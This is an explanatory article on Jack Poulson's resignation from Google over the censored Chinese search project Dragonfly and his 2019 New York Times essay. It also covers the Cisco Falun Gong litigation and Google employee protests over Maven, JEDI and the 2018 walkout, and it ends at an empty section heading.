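# Jack Poulson's 2019 New York Times Essay on Conscientious Objection at Google

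## Poulson's resignation and the essay he wrote about it

Jack Poulson, a mathematician, resigned from Google in August 2018 over Project Dragonfly, a prototype search engine that the company was building to meet the Chinese state's censorship and surveillance demands. On 23 April 2019 the New York Times published his opinion essay drawing on the episode, originally under the headline *Tech Needs More Conscientious Objectors* (2019). Poulson argued that technology companies must answer for how others use their tools, that courts and public shaming rarely make them do so, and that employees who organise sometimes can. He asked for laws to protect employees who refuse work or disclose it.

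A conscientious objector is someone who refuses, for reasons of conscience, to do something they would otherwise have to do. A whistleblower is someone who discloses suspected wrongdoing in an organisation to its managers, the authorities or the public. Collective action means workers acting together, by petition, refusal, walkout or union, to change an employer's decision.

### Poulson's work at Google

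Poulson earned a doctorate in computational and applied mathematics from the University of Texas at Austin in 2012, according to the Centre for Investigative Journalism's short biography, *Jack Poulson*. He then was an assistant professor of computational science and engineering at Georgia Tech and of mathematics at Stanford. Poulson (2024) listed the same two posts in a sworn court statement, *Declaration of Jack Poulson*, and gave his title at Google as senior research scientist.

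Poulson told The Intercept, an investigative news site, that he joined Google in May 2016. He worked at its headquarters in Mountain View, California, until July 2017 and then from Toronto. He worked on "international query analysis", making Google's search results more accurate across many languages. Dragonfly was a search engine for Chinese speakers, so Google could have built his work into it without telling him. He did not work on the project and did not know it existed until the press exposed it.

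Poulson had disagreed with Google before Dragonfly. *Jack Poulson*, a case study by the whistleblower support group AIWI, describes him as one of the many employees who objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage.

### What Dragonfly was

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 until 2010, when it closed the service, citing Chinese government efforts to limit free speech, block websites and hack into Gmail accounts. On 1 August 2018 The Intercept revealed, based on internal documents and people who knew the plans, that Google intended to return. Work had begun in the spring of 2017 and sped up after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met a senior Chinese official that December. Engineers had written an Android app, in versions called "Maotai" and "Longfei", and had already demonstrated it to the Chinese government. Google would operate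 it through a joint venture with a company not named in the documents.

The app would identify websites blocked by China's national filter, the Great Firewall, and remove them from the first page of results, with a notice that some results might be missing because of legal requirements. The documents gave the BBC and Wikipedia as examples. For certain "sensitive" queries, the app would return no results. The same blacklists applied to image search, spell check and suggested searches, so the app would not suggest banned subjects to users.

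On 14 September, The Intercept reported that prototypes linked the app to the user's phone number. Anyone who obtained the records could trace a search to a person, and Chinese security agencies might question or detain people for what they searched. The joint venture's staff would be able to update the blacklists, which raised doubts about how much control Google's US executives would keep. The system also appeared to replace weather and air pollution readings with figures from an unnamed source in Beijing. One person at Google feared that those figures would understate the toxins in the air.

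The Intercept (2018) reported that only a few hundred of the company's 88,000 employees, or about 0.35 percent, had been briefed before the exposure.

### The resignation

Poulson described his last month at Google in an article for The Intercept in December 2018. After the Dragonfly story broke, a colleague who had secretly worked on the project wrote on an internal forum that it was "just as bad as the leak mentions" and that they had asked to leave it. Poulson then began pressing his team and managers for an official company response. Meanwhile, he and other employees searched Google's source code, most of which any engineer could read. Google had closed off much of Dragonfly, but in the parts they could see, they found a blacklist containing "human rights" and "Nobel prize", code that showed only Chinese air quality data from a source in Beijing, and the link between searches and phone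 numbers.

Poulson learned about the project from outside it, through the press, his colleagues and the code. These sources are good evidence of what the prototype could do, but weaker evidence of what Google's executives meant to do with it, because he knew little about their intentions beyond what they chose to tell him.

In mid-August employees circulated a letter declaring a "code yellow", Google's internal alert for a crisis. More than 1,400 signed it, asking for an ombudsman and for a say in what the company built. Poulson worked remotely and had no contact with the organisers. He waited for the next company-wide meeting, and when it passed without a substantive answer he decided to leave. On 20 August he gave his manager two weeks' notice in a six-page list of objections, which he also posted on an internal network that most employees could read.

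He wrote in the letter that giving in to censorship and surveillance in exchange for access to the Chinese market was "a forfeiture of our values and governmental negotiating position across the globe". He expected other governments to cite Google's concessions in China when they made their own demands. He also believed that Dragonfly broke the AI Principles published two months earlier, in which Google ruled out building any technology whose purpose conflicts with generally accepted standards of human rights and international law.

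Some colleagues urged Poulson to stay because Google might still drop the launch. He told The Intercept that he would have no chance of changing the company's decision once it was final, but that resigning beforehand had "some chance of impact".

Poulson spent his remaining days handing over projects and discussing the letter with increasingly senior managers. On the evening before his last day, he met Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, through whom he was communicating with Pichai. Dean defended the project, and Poulson left disappointed. On 31 August he worked late and turned in his badge and laptop when the office was empty.

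### Speaking publicly

Poulson wrote in December that he initially had "no intention of speaking with the press". He changed his mind after reading an interview with John Hennessy, the chair of Google's parent company Alphabet, who had remarked that forms of censorship exist virtually everywhere. In mid-September Poulson told The Intercept that he had resigned and why, and on 19 September the site published his letter in full.

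Poulson thought that about five employees had resigned over Dragonfly. BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Quitting Over The Company's Secretive China Search Project* reported that a list circulating inside Google named seven who had resigned, but those seven cited a lack of corporate transparency, so the two counts may cover different people. Either count is a very small share of Google's employees. Google would not discuss Poulson's departure, saying it did not comment on individual employees.

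On 24 September he wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee, which was about to question Google's chief privacy officer, Keith Enright, at a hearing on consumer data privacy. His letter is in the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-893*. In it he said that he could "directly verify" four parts of Dragonfly:

- a prototype interface with which a Chinese joint venture company could look up a user's searches by phone number;
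- a blacklist of search terms, among them "human rights" in English, "student protest" and "Nobel prize" in Mandarin, and a great many phrases about Xi Jinping and other Communist Party figures;
- code to ensure that Chinese users saw only air quality data approved by their government;
- a "catastrophic failure" of Google's internal privacy review, which one of the reviewers described as actively subverted.

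The first three items agree with what The Intercept had reported ten days earlier. On the fourth, Poulson passed on a reviewer's judgement. In its article on the letter, The Intercept cited its own sources, who said the reviewers had approved parts of the code after hearing that it involved no user data. When the reviewers looked again in August, according to these sources, they concluded that the Dragonfly engineers had seriously and purposely misled them.

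Poulson also asked the senators to raise the concerns of 14 human rights organisations with Enright, and to help protect "the environment needed for future whistleblowers". He did not yet say what this protection should involve. Enright told the hearing that he was "not clear on the contours" of the project. A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's search work was "exploratory" and that it was not close to launching a search product in China.

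Poulson's December article partly answered replies of this kind. He complained that every conversation about Dragonfly shifted from its details, which he thought indefensible, to vague talk of difficult compromises. He asked Pichai to address the surveillance features directly and to explain how the project fitted the AI Principles.

### The essay of April 2019

By the time the essay appeared, Poulson had founded Tech Inquiry, a nonprofit that investigates surveillance and weapons companies' dealings with governments. He opened the essay with a remark from his exit interview at Google. Someone he did not name told him that the company could "forgive your politics" so long as he did not do "something unforgivable, like speaking to the press".

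According to Poulson's December article, he was not planning to talk to reporters when he left Google, and by his own account he went to them because of Hennessy's interview. It is therefore too simple to say that Google tried to silence him and he spoke anyway. The article is compatible with the remark, since an employer can warn someone against something he has no plan to do. But the remark rests on Poulson's recollection, and he had not mentioned it in December. At most it is evidence of what one person at Google considered unforgivable.

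The essay also condenses the events of August. Poulson wrote that he had spent a month arguing inside the company "resignation letter in hand". He did argue for a month, but he circulated the letter on 20 August, eleven days before he left.

Poulson's premise is that companies can no longer build tools and amass data without regard to who uses them and for what purpose. He rejected Google executives' defence that the phone-number prototype was within existing norms. He conceded that a complaint from one ordinary engineer will not make a company act against its financial interests, which leaves the question of who or what can.

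Poulson next argued that outside pressure usually fails. His example from the courts was a lawsuit by members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement against the network equipment maker Cisco, which was still pending on appeal after nearly a decade. For public shaming, he returned to Yahoo, which had given Chinese police the account details of the journalist Shi Tao. A congressional committee berated Yahoo's co-founder Jerry Yang for this while Shi was in prison. Poulson called the record of shaming "mixed", and one of his own examples supports that description. The equipment maker Thermo Fisher said it would stop selling in Xinjiang after the New York Times reported that the company's DNA analysers were aiding the surveillance of Uighurs there.

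Poulson then credited Google employees with stopping an Air Force contract, ending the company's part in Maven and contributing to its withdrawal from JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. In his view, collective action at Google peaked with the walkout of 1 November 2018, when 20,000 employees protested against the company's handling of sexual harassment. He wrote that the resistance of Google's own privacy team to management was Dragonfly's only major setback, and that it had done more to hinder the project than bad press, Congress or the vice president.

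Poulson concluded that if workers can do what courts and newspapers mostly cannot, the law should protect whistleblowers, conscientious objectors and the organising that collective action requires. He proposed a legal defence fund to encourage more disclosures and urged North American legislators to guarantee whistleblower protections like those the European Union had just passed. Ideally, he added, they would also support an instrument binding businesses to uphold human rights under international law.

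In September 2018, Poulson told The Intercept that someone with a serious ethical disagreement should resign, and he was surprised at "how little solidarity" there was over Dragonfly. His 2019 essay put more emphasis on collective action. His own resignation takes up little more than the opening, and nearly all the successes he lists were achieved by people who stayed at Google and acted together.

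### Headlines and revisions

The text changed within hours of publication. News Sniffer, a website that records successive versions of news articles, captured a new paragraph about three hours after the first version. In it Poulson wrote that organising had succeeded in the cases of Maven and JEDI, where the AI Principles were the stated reason for the cancellations. On Dragonfly, he went on, even the collective action of key employees had not produced a public statement that the project would have violated Google's human rights commitment. (Google did not declare the project over until July 2019.)

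The first version of the essay went straight from the walkout to the claim that direct action by tech workers was "undeniably effective". The later version included the same claim, but preceded by a statement that direct action had brought no such admission in the case over which Poulson resigned.

About an hour later, the headline became *I Used to Work for Google. I Am a Conscientious Objector* (2019), but the body did not change. The phrase "conscientious objectors" appears once in the body, beside "whistle-blowers", in the sentence about whom the law should protect. Poulson does not apply it to himself in the body.

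## Who answers for how technology is used

Poulson held that a company shares responsibility for what a government does with the company's tools. Google's executives defended Dragonfly on several grounds, mostly in private. Poulson is the only source for the private arguments, and the executives may have made them more persuasively than his account suggests.

### Google's defences and Poulson's replies

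According to Poulson's essay in The New York Times, executives told employees that the phone-number prototype was within existing norms because governments make law enforcement demands of Google all the time. Google does have to answer lawful demands wherever it operates, but an agency normally asks about a particular person, and the company can examine and contest the request. Because the Chinese joint venture would have controlled Dragonfly's phone-number lookup, a request might never have reached Google's lawyers.

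The executives also asked where the demonstrable harm was. Nobody could point to any because Google had not launched the product, but the same would be true of any prototype, however dangerous. As evidence of the risk, Poulson recalled in his December 2018 article for The Intercept that Google had left China in 2010 after Beijing hacked into its source code to reach the Gmail accounts of Chinese dissidents. A government that hacked Google to get dissidents' information would very probably use such information if Google handed it over.

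Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, gave Poulson two further arguments when they met. He said that Google would censor only a small number of queries, and he compared Chinese surveillance to the secret warrants that American agencies obtain under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to find foreign spies. The comparison is partly fair, since people under surveillance in either country may never learn of it. But an American agency needs a judge's approval for such a warrant, and the phrases on Dragonfly's blacklist, such as "human rights" and "student protest", are unrelated to spying.

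A little over a week after Vice President Mike Pence called on Google to end Dragonfly, Pichai said publicly that the company would not need to censor "well over 99 percent" of queries. Poulson replied that human rights and basic political speech "are not an ignorable edge case". He was right that the percentage is a poor measure. People seldom search for political subjects, so a censor can block all of those searches and still leave nearly all queries alone. The figure also doesn't account for surveillance, because the app tied searches to phone numbers whether or not it censored them.

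Pichai's figure does support a different point, that a censored Google might still have been useful to people in China. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chair, called it "a legitimate question" whether they would benefit on balance, and said he did not know the answer. Poulson did not weigh that benefit in his article. He instead cited Hennessy's remark that anyone who does business in China compromises some of their core values. He treated this as an admission that Dragonfly compromised Google's values, and asked Pichai to address that compromise honestly.

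### Grounds for objecting

Poulson told Kevin Taghabon, who interviewed him for a Canadian socialist website in *Google and Censorship* (2018), that many mainland Chinese employees at Google believed only Chinese citizens should have a say, which excluded him. He answered with what he called the central thesis of his resignation letter, that conceding in China would weaken protection for activists elsewhere. Governments already blur the line between protected activism and threats to national security. If an American company abandoned human rights activists, the clearest case for protection, he doubted it would stand up for union organisers or for movements such as Occupy and Black Lives Matter.

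This is a prediction, and Poulson offered little evidence for it. In the interview, he gave no example of a government that had cited Google's earlier censored service in China when making its own demands. Dragonfly could not serve as an example because it never launched. Poulson also left because he did not want to contribute to the erosion of dissidents' protection or profit from it, a reason that did not depend on any prediction.

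Taghabon asked Poulson what he would advise others in the industry. Poulson said that human rights are better defined than ethics, and ethics better defined than politics. He therefore advised employees who see a human rights violation to call it one, and to fall back on ethics, and then on politics, only when the stronger claim is not available. He gave a tactical reason, that companies repeatedly dismiss internal critics as a vocal political minority. The remark from his exit interview, that Google could "forgive your politics", likewise reduced an objection to politics.

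The advice is sound because an employee can point to treaties and the company's own commitments instead of a personal opinion. But it does not settle the real disagreement over Dragonfly, which was how much help to an abusive government makes a company complicit. Even a well-defined right may be unenforceable, as the lawsuit against Cisco later showed.

### Yahoo and Thermo Fisher

Poulson used Yahoo as an example of where the "existing norms" defence can lead. The journalist Shi Tao had anonymously posted Communist Party instructions not to report on the fifteenth anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Yahoo traced him for the Chinese authorities and gave them his email account, IP address and other personal information. In October 2005 the writer Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize five years later, published an open letter to Yahoo's chairman, Jerry Yang. He wrote that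 this information was some of the most important evidence used to convict Shi, and he implied that Yahoo had cooperated partly because of its recent deal to buy 40 percent of the Chinese company Alibaba.

Yang appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2007. Shi was then serving a ten-year sentence, which was later cut to eight and a half years. Yang argued that Yahoo had complied with ordinary law enforcement, defended the company's commitment to human rights and stressed the importance of the Chinese market. The committee's chairman, Tom Lantos, told Yahoo's leaders that "morally you are pygmies".

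Poulson saw the same defence in Google's handling of Dragonfly, and the parallel is close. The Yahoo case is also the best answer to the executives' question about harm, since a routine request for account details helped put a journalist in prison. It is less clear as evidence that outside pressure fails. The hearing did not free Shi, but a week later Yahoo settled a lawsuit over its part in his and another dissident's imprisonment. The plaintiffs had relied partly on the Alien Tort Statute, which Falun Gong members later used against Cisco.

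Thermo Fisher gave way faster. It promised to stop its sales in Xinjiang after the New York Times reported in 2019 that its DNA analysers were being used against Uighurs, a mostly Muslim ethnic group. But in June 2021 the newspaper reported that police in Xinjiang were still buying Thermo Fisher equipment through Chinese resellers.

### The Falun Gong suit against Cisco

In 1999 China banned Falun Gong, which had tens of millions of followers. On 19 May 2011 a group of its members sued Cisco in a federal court in California. They alleged that Cisco had helped design and maintain the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that Chinese police used to identify, detain and torture believers.

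In *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, set out the plaintiffs' allegations. They alleged that Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, met President Jiang Zemin repeatedly from 1998 onward to discuss the surveillance system. They said Cisco's brochures at trade shows in Beijing presented its services as useful to the *douzheng* of Falun Gong, a word they translated as "violent struggle". Engineers in San Jose then allegedly built a library of "signatures", patterns of internet activity that revealed individual believers. According to the plaintiffs, the system's databases also held details of believers' families, which interrogators used to threaten believers during forced conversion sessions.

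Cisco denied customising its equipment to suppress Falun Gong. In a statement quoted in Friends of Falun Gong's *New evidence in Cisco/Falun Gong suits?*, the company said there was "no basis for these allegations". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which backed Cisco in court, said the company's sales of networking hardware and software were lawful and permitted by US Commerce Department regulations.

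The Alien Tort Statute, on which the plaintiffs mainly relied, is a single sentence from 1789. It gives federal courts jurisdiction to hear a foreigner's civil suit over a wrong committed "in violation of the law of nations", but does not list the wrongs for which someone may sue. Congress passed it after attacks on foreign diplomats in America had caused diplomatic trouble. Plaintiffs rarely used it until 1980, when an appeals court allowed a suit over torture abroad.

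In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court let judges recognise new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute if the international rule was definite and widely accepted, and if allowing the suit was prudent given its effects on foreign policy and the role of Congress. The court later narrowed the statute. In 2013 it barred suits over conduct outside the United States, in 2018 it barred suits against foreign corporations, and in 2021 it held that general corporate activity in the United States was not enough to support a suit over conduct abroad.

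The plaintiffs accused Cisco of aiding and abetting torture, which means helping others commit it, rather than of torturing anyone itself. The Ninth Circuit required that the company's assistance have a substantial effect on the violation and that the company know it was assisting one.

Judge Edward Davila dismissed the suit in 2014. According to Courthouse News, he found the link between Cisco's work in San Jose and the abuses in China too weak for an American court. He also found that the plaintiffs had not shown Cisco knew the police might torture the people they caught, and he noted that China could use the system for ordinary crime control.

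Poulson misread this ruling in his essay. He wrote of the court's "acknowledgment" that Cisco had built features designed specifically to find, track and suppress Falun Gong. In Davila's order, which Cisco (2025) reprinted in its petition to the Supreme Court, those words come from the judge's summary of the plaintiffs' allegations. Davila did write that the plaintiffs had "properly pled" that Cisco customised the system for Chinese law enforcement, but that finding concerned the complaint and left open whether the allegation was true.

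The plaintiffs appealed, and the Ninth Circuit first heard argument in April 2017. It then waited for the Supreme Court to decide two of the cases that narrowed the statute, so the appeal was still pending in April 2019, when Poulson wrote that the failure to punish Cisco had "set a precedent" for American companies to build artificial intelligence for political oppression abroad. Legally, this was premature, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts and the Ninth Circuit could still have reversed it.

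In July 2023 the Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal. It ruled two to one that the suit against Cisco could go ahead because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that the company knowingly gave substantial help and did much of the work in the United States. It also revived a claim by the one American plaintiff, Charles Lee, against two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. Judge Morgan Christen dissented on the Alien Tort Statute, reasoning that a verdict against Cisco would require finding that Chinese authorities had violated international law, which could damage relations with China. The full court declined to rehear the case in 2024, with six judges dissenting.

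### The Supreme Court's ruling

In January 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear Cisco's appeal on whether either statute allows suits for aiding and abetting (*Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I*, 2026). It declined to consider whether a company must intend an abuse or merely know of it. On 23 June the Court ended the claims against Cisco by six votes to three (*Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, 2026).

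Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, went further than the case required. She held that courts may not create any new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute, which disposed of aiding and abetting as well. Her argument ran as follows:

- The statute gives courts the power to hear cases, and Congress has the power to decide who may sue over what.
- Suits under the statute nearly always touch on foreign policy, which is the business of Congress and the president.
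- Since *Sosa*, the Supreme Court has held that a single sound reason to defer to Congress is enough to stop judges from creating a right to sue. With international law there will always be one.
- Congress had already provided a remedy of its own in the Torture Victim Protection Act.

Barrett concluded that the class of new suits *Sosa* had allowed for was "a null set", and noted that the court had never approved one. She did not rule out suits over the three wrongs that lawyers recognised in 1789: piracy, violations of safe conduct and offences against ambassadors.

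Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent that Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined on this point, accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. The statute does not mention piracy or ambassadors either, so she saw no reason to let judges infer those grounds and no others. She cited opinions from the 1790s in which Thomas Jefferson and two attorneys general accepted suits over other wrongs, such as the abduction of slaves from foreign territory. She thought judges should weigh foreign policy case by case. In this case, Congress and successive administrations had publicly condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China had not filed an objection.

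Sotomayor has the stronger historical argument, since Barrett relied mainly on changes in the court's own doctrine after 2004. Barrett's position on Congress is harder to dismiss, because the dissenters would have let judges decide which foreign abuses American companies must pay for, and Congress could settle that question itself at any time. The executives won more easily because the 1991 act applies to a person who "subjects" someone to torture, and every justice except Sotomayor agreed that the word does not cover those who only help.

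Cisco won without any court hearing evidence about what it built or what its managers knew. Before the Supreme Court, it did not dispute that international law forbids torture and the six other abuses the plaintiffs alleged, or that international law condemns those who assist in them. It argued, with the support of the US government, that American judges should not open their courts to such claims. The judges took the plaintiffs' account as true, as they must when a defendant asks them to dismiss a suit before trial. After fifteen years, that account has been neither proved nor refuted.

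The Supreme Court's Cisco ruling supports Poulson's low opinion of the courts and sets a far broader precedent than the one he claimed in 2019, though it does not approve what Cisco allegedly did. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief on the plaintiffs' side, argued in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026) that companies may now help repressive governments without civil liability. This overstates the ruling, which removed one kind of lawsuit but left other laws, including export controls, in place.

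According to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026), virtually all claims against companies under the Alien Tort Statute had alleged aiding and abetting. Sotomayor cited a count of 300 suits up to 2022, of which only 52 succeeded. But Barrett noted that many other plaintiffs had obtained large settlements. In *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026), the law firm White & Case expected such settlements to decrease. A company has less reason to settle, as Yahoo did, when it can expect a judge to dismiss the case.

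Other defendants soon invoked the decision. In a 14 July brief, CACI (2026), an American military contractor, asked an appeals court to throw out a judgment holding it liable for its employees' alleged part in a conspiracy to abuse detainees in Iraq.

Victims still have other ways to sue. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026), whose author had also filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, predicts that future cases will rely on the 1991 torture act, the federal law against human trafficking, or foreign law. Scheffer adds state courts and courts abroad. The two federal laws would do little for people like the Falun Gong plaintiffs. The torture act now covers those who inflict or order torture but not those who supply the equipment, and the trafficking law covers forced labour, only one of the abuses they alleged. Congress would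 have to pass a new law to give them a right to sue companies that aid such abuses.

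## What worker protest achieved at Google

If courts seldom hold companies responsible for their tools, Poulson's argument depends heavily on what employees can do. He called direct action by tech workers "undeniably effective", but elsewhere in the essay, in a passage that the technology news site VentureBeat quoted, he wrote only that dissenters "can sometimes make a difference". His examples came mostly from Google in 2018. The company changed course in most of them, but it usually had other reasons besides the protests.

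### The Group of Nine

Early in 2018, a group of engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature called an air gap, which physically separates computers from others on a network so a government agency can keep its data on its own hardware. Google wanted the feature to help it win sensitive military contracts. Colleagues came to know the engineers as the "Group of Nine".

Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) relied on unnamed current and former employees. One said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, had agreed to postpone the air gap feature, and another said the engineers who refused to build it had reduced its scope. Poulson counted the episode as the end of an Air Force contract, but Bloomberg mentioned no such contract and could not establish whether Google had abandoned the air gap. The feature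 was not very difficult to build, so Google could easily have given the work to other engineers.

The refusal therefore won a delay, and perhaps nothing else. Its effect on colleagues may have mattered more, since Bloomberg's sources called the refusal a catalyst for the larger protests against Project Maven.

### Maven and the AI Principles

Google joined Maven as a subcontractor in 2017. Most employees outside the cloud division learned of it the following February, after an internal post by an engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, drew attention to it, according to an account published by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Executives told staff that the work was defensive, but many engineers feared that the military would use it to choose targets for killing.

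*Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), a Fortune article based on interviews with 32 current and former employees, describes the campaign that followed. Employees wrote to Pichai asking him to cancel the contract, and nearly 5,000 eventually signed. The organisers made sure someone asked about Maven at every weekly company meeting, and they counted the people who resigned over it. A few employees refused to interview job candidates. Management held three town halls on the ethics of AI, but the pressure continued, and in April 2018 the letter reached the New York Times. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

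Pichai later played down the protest, saying "We don't run the company by referendum" and explaining that he had listened to the people who actually worked on AI. His explanation is partly compatible with the protest having mattered, because several senior engineers had objected to Maven before most of the company knew about it. The contract was also large enough to matter. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff it was worth $9 million, but according to later reports Google expected $15 million and hoped for as much as $250 million. Of Poulson's military examples, Maven is the one where protest most plausibly decided the outcome, because management had defended the project for months and gave it up only after the campaign had grown and become public.

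The protesters did not get everything they asked for. Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it. Their letter, which Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* quoted, also asked for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". The AI Principles of June 2018 were narrower. In them Google promised not to develop AI for four kinds of technology:

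- anything likely to do more harm than good;
- weapons, and anything else built mainly to injure people;
- surveillance that breaks international norms;
- anything meant for a purpose that conflicts with human rights or international law.

Google could still sell to the military under these rules, and it went on pursuing Pentagon cloud contracts.

### JEDI

In October 2018 Google said it would not bid for JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract. The company gave two reasons, according to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*: it "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles", and parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have.

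In the revised essay, Poulson wrote that the AI Principles were the stated reason for ending both Maven and JEDI. They were one of two stated reasons for ending JEDI. The timing counts against his claim about Maven, because Google published the principles after it had promised not to renew that contract.

Google's missing certifications were a real obstacle. Amazon and Microsoft had the "High" approval needed to hold sensitive government data, while Google had only "Moderate". Bloomberg reported in June that Google might struggle to win parts of JEDI without measures such as the air gap. The Group of Nine may therefore have contributed to the second reason, the missing certifications, as well as the first, although Google already trailed its rivals.

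Google also remained interested in the work. In *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10 Billion Cloud Competition*, the blogger pbokelly (2018) quoted a company spokesman who told Bloomberg that Google would have bid for portions of JEDI if the Pentagon had opened it to several suppliers. According to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, Pichai had secretly visited the Pentagon in late September to smooth relations. Protest probably made it easier for Google to withdraw, but Google also had little to gain by bidding on a contract it expected to lose.

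### The walkout

The November 2018 walkout took place in 50 cities. A week earlier, the New York Times had reported that Google paid Andy Rubin, a former executive, $90 million when he left, despite an accusation of sexual misconduct that the company found credible. Rubin said the article contained inaccuracies.

The protesters wanted Google to end forced arbitration, which required employees to settle disputes with the company privately instead of in court. Google ended it for sexual harassment claims within days of the walkout and entirely in February 2019, according to the ACLU's *There's a Battle Brewing at Google Over Employee Speech*. Protest is by far the most likely cause, because Google changed a specific policy almost as soon as 20,000 people demanded it. The newspaper's revelations also helped, and Pichai had told staff beforehand that he supported the walkout.

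It was the only one of the walkout's demands that Google met, according to Kowitt. The company would not put a workers' representative on its board. The walkout showed that staff could change how Google treated them, but it is weaker evidence that they could change what Google built and for whom, which was Poulson's main concern.

### The privacy team and Dragonfly

Poulson thought the privacy team's resistance had hindered Dragonfly more than bad press or politicians had. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) explained how. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory that sent its visitors' searches to Baidu, the country's leading search engine. Dragonfly engineers collected those searches, looked up the websites Google would show for them, and used a tool called BeaconTower to check which ones the Great Firewall blocked.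 They then compiled a blacklist of thousands of sites.

Google's privacy staff should have reviewed this use of people's searches, but nobody had told them about it. When they found out, they confronted the executives in charge, and Google barred the engineers from using the data. The engineers then had to use Chinese-language searches from countries such as the United States and Malaysia, which differed so much from searches made in China that the team could hardly improve Dragonfly's accuracy. Google moved several groups of engineers to other projects, and two sources told The Intercept that the dispute had effectively ended work on the search engine.

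The privacy team learned about the data from The Intercept's reporting in August 2018, so Poulson was wrong to rank the team's resistance so far above the bad press that prompted it. Unlike the other protesters, the team had the job of reviewing such projects. It could appeal to an existing company rule rather than only make requests, as the petition signers did.

The Intercept had reported in November that executives shut the privacy and security teams out of the project. According to AIWI's case study, Google's director of security and privacy publicly disputed this.

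Management gave another explanation for the project's decline. In December Caesar Sengupta, an executive who helped lead Dragonfly, wrote to its staff that they had heard at a meeting "back in July" that the project could not make much progress for the time being. The meeting took place before the press exposed Dragonfly. There is reason to doubt this account, because Sengupta had an interest in making the retreat look like ordinary planning and Google had originally meant to launch between January and April 2019. But if he was right, the project was in difficulty before anyone could protest.

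### How Dragonfly ended

Google's leaders would not rule out a later launch, so a group of employees who had not worked on Dragonfly began to monitor its code. The Intercept (2019) reported on 4 March that they had found about 500 changes in December and more than 400 in January and February. About 100 people were still assigned to the project's part of the budget. Other sources at Google suggested that engineers were finishing old tasks on their managers' instructions. The group's figures are compatible with this, since monthly changes fell by about half after December. Google called the reports "wholly inaccurate speculation", according to TechSpot (2019).

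On 16 July 2019 Senator Josh Hawley asked Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, whether the company had abandoned Dragonfly. "Yes, we have terminated that", Bhatia replied, according to the transcript in *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019), from Hawley's office.

Poulson's essay cannot have caused the decision, although it had appeared less than three months earlier. Google told BuzzFeed News that Bhatia had announced nothing new, and pointed to its March 2019 statement that nobody was working on search in China and that the team had moved to other projects. In December 2018, The Intercept's sources had already described the project as effectively over. Poulson's resignation and his letter to the Senate came early enough to have added to the pressure. Amnesty International's *Google must fully commit to never censor search in China* (2019) credited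 hundreds of Google employees, more than 70 human rights organisations and thousands of members of the public.

When Google described Dragonfly as terminated, it did not make the statement Poulson wanted, that the project would have violated its commitment to human rights. BuzzFeed News asked whether "terminated" ruled out a censored search app in future, and a spokesperson repeated that the company had no plans to launch one. In written answers in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Questions for the Record for Karan Bhatia*, Google said it would consult its employees and others as it considered "ways to serve users in China consistent with Google's values". In April 2020 Google (2020) cited the AI Principles as a restatement of its human rights commitment, but neither this reply nor the earlier ones conceded that Dragonfly had conflicted with that commitment.

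Ross LaJeunesse, Google's former head of international relations, offered a possible reason. He began lobbying for a formal human rights policy in 2017, and said senior executives always found a way to refuse. Kent Walker, the company's chief lawyer, reportedly worried that a formal commitment could increase Google's legal liability. Engadget's *Former Google exec says he was pushed out for defending human rights* (2020) quoted Google's reply that its commitment to human rights was "unwavering" and reported its claim that LaJeunesse had turned down another post at the same level and pay. LaJeunesse was running for the Senate when he spoke out, so he stood to gain from the attention. But his account is plausible, because a plaintiff could use an admission about Dragonfly against the company.

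### When rivals take the work

When Google refuses a contract, another company can take it. According to AIWI, Poulson analysed federal contract records after founding Tech Inquiry and found that Amazon and Microsoft had won military contracts worth $50 million when Google withdrew from Maven. Fortune (2019) reported that several companies besides Google were working on the programme, including Clarifai, a New York company. An employee there, Liz O'Sullivan, wrote to its chief executive in January 2019 to ask about the military uses of its technology, Fortune reported.

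Microsoft employees answered the objection in an open letter urging their company not to bid for JEDI. They said that if another company picked up the contract, they would ask its workers to refuse as well. "A race to the bottom is not an ethical position", they wrote. This is a good reply to an employer who uses rivals as an excuse, but it is much weaker as a plan for stopping a military programme, because the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier.

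Poulson's research therefore indicates that the Maven protest ended Google's part in the programme but not the programme itself. That may be enough for someone who mainly wants to avoid contributing to drone strikes, but it is not enough for someone who wants to prevent them.

### Retaliation and dismissals

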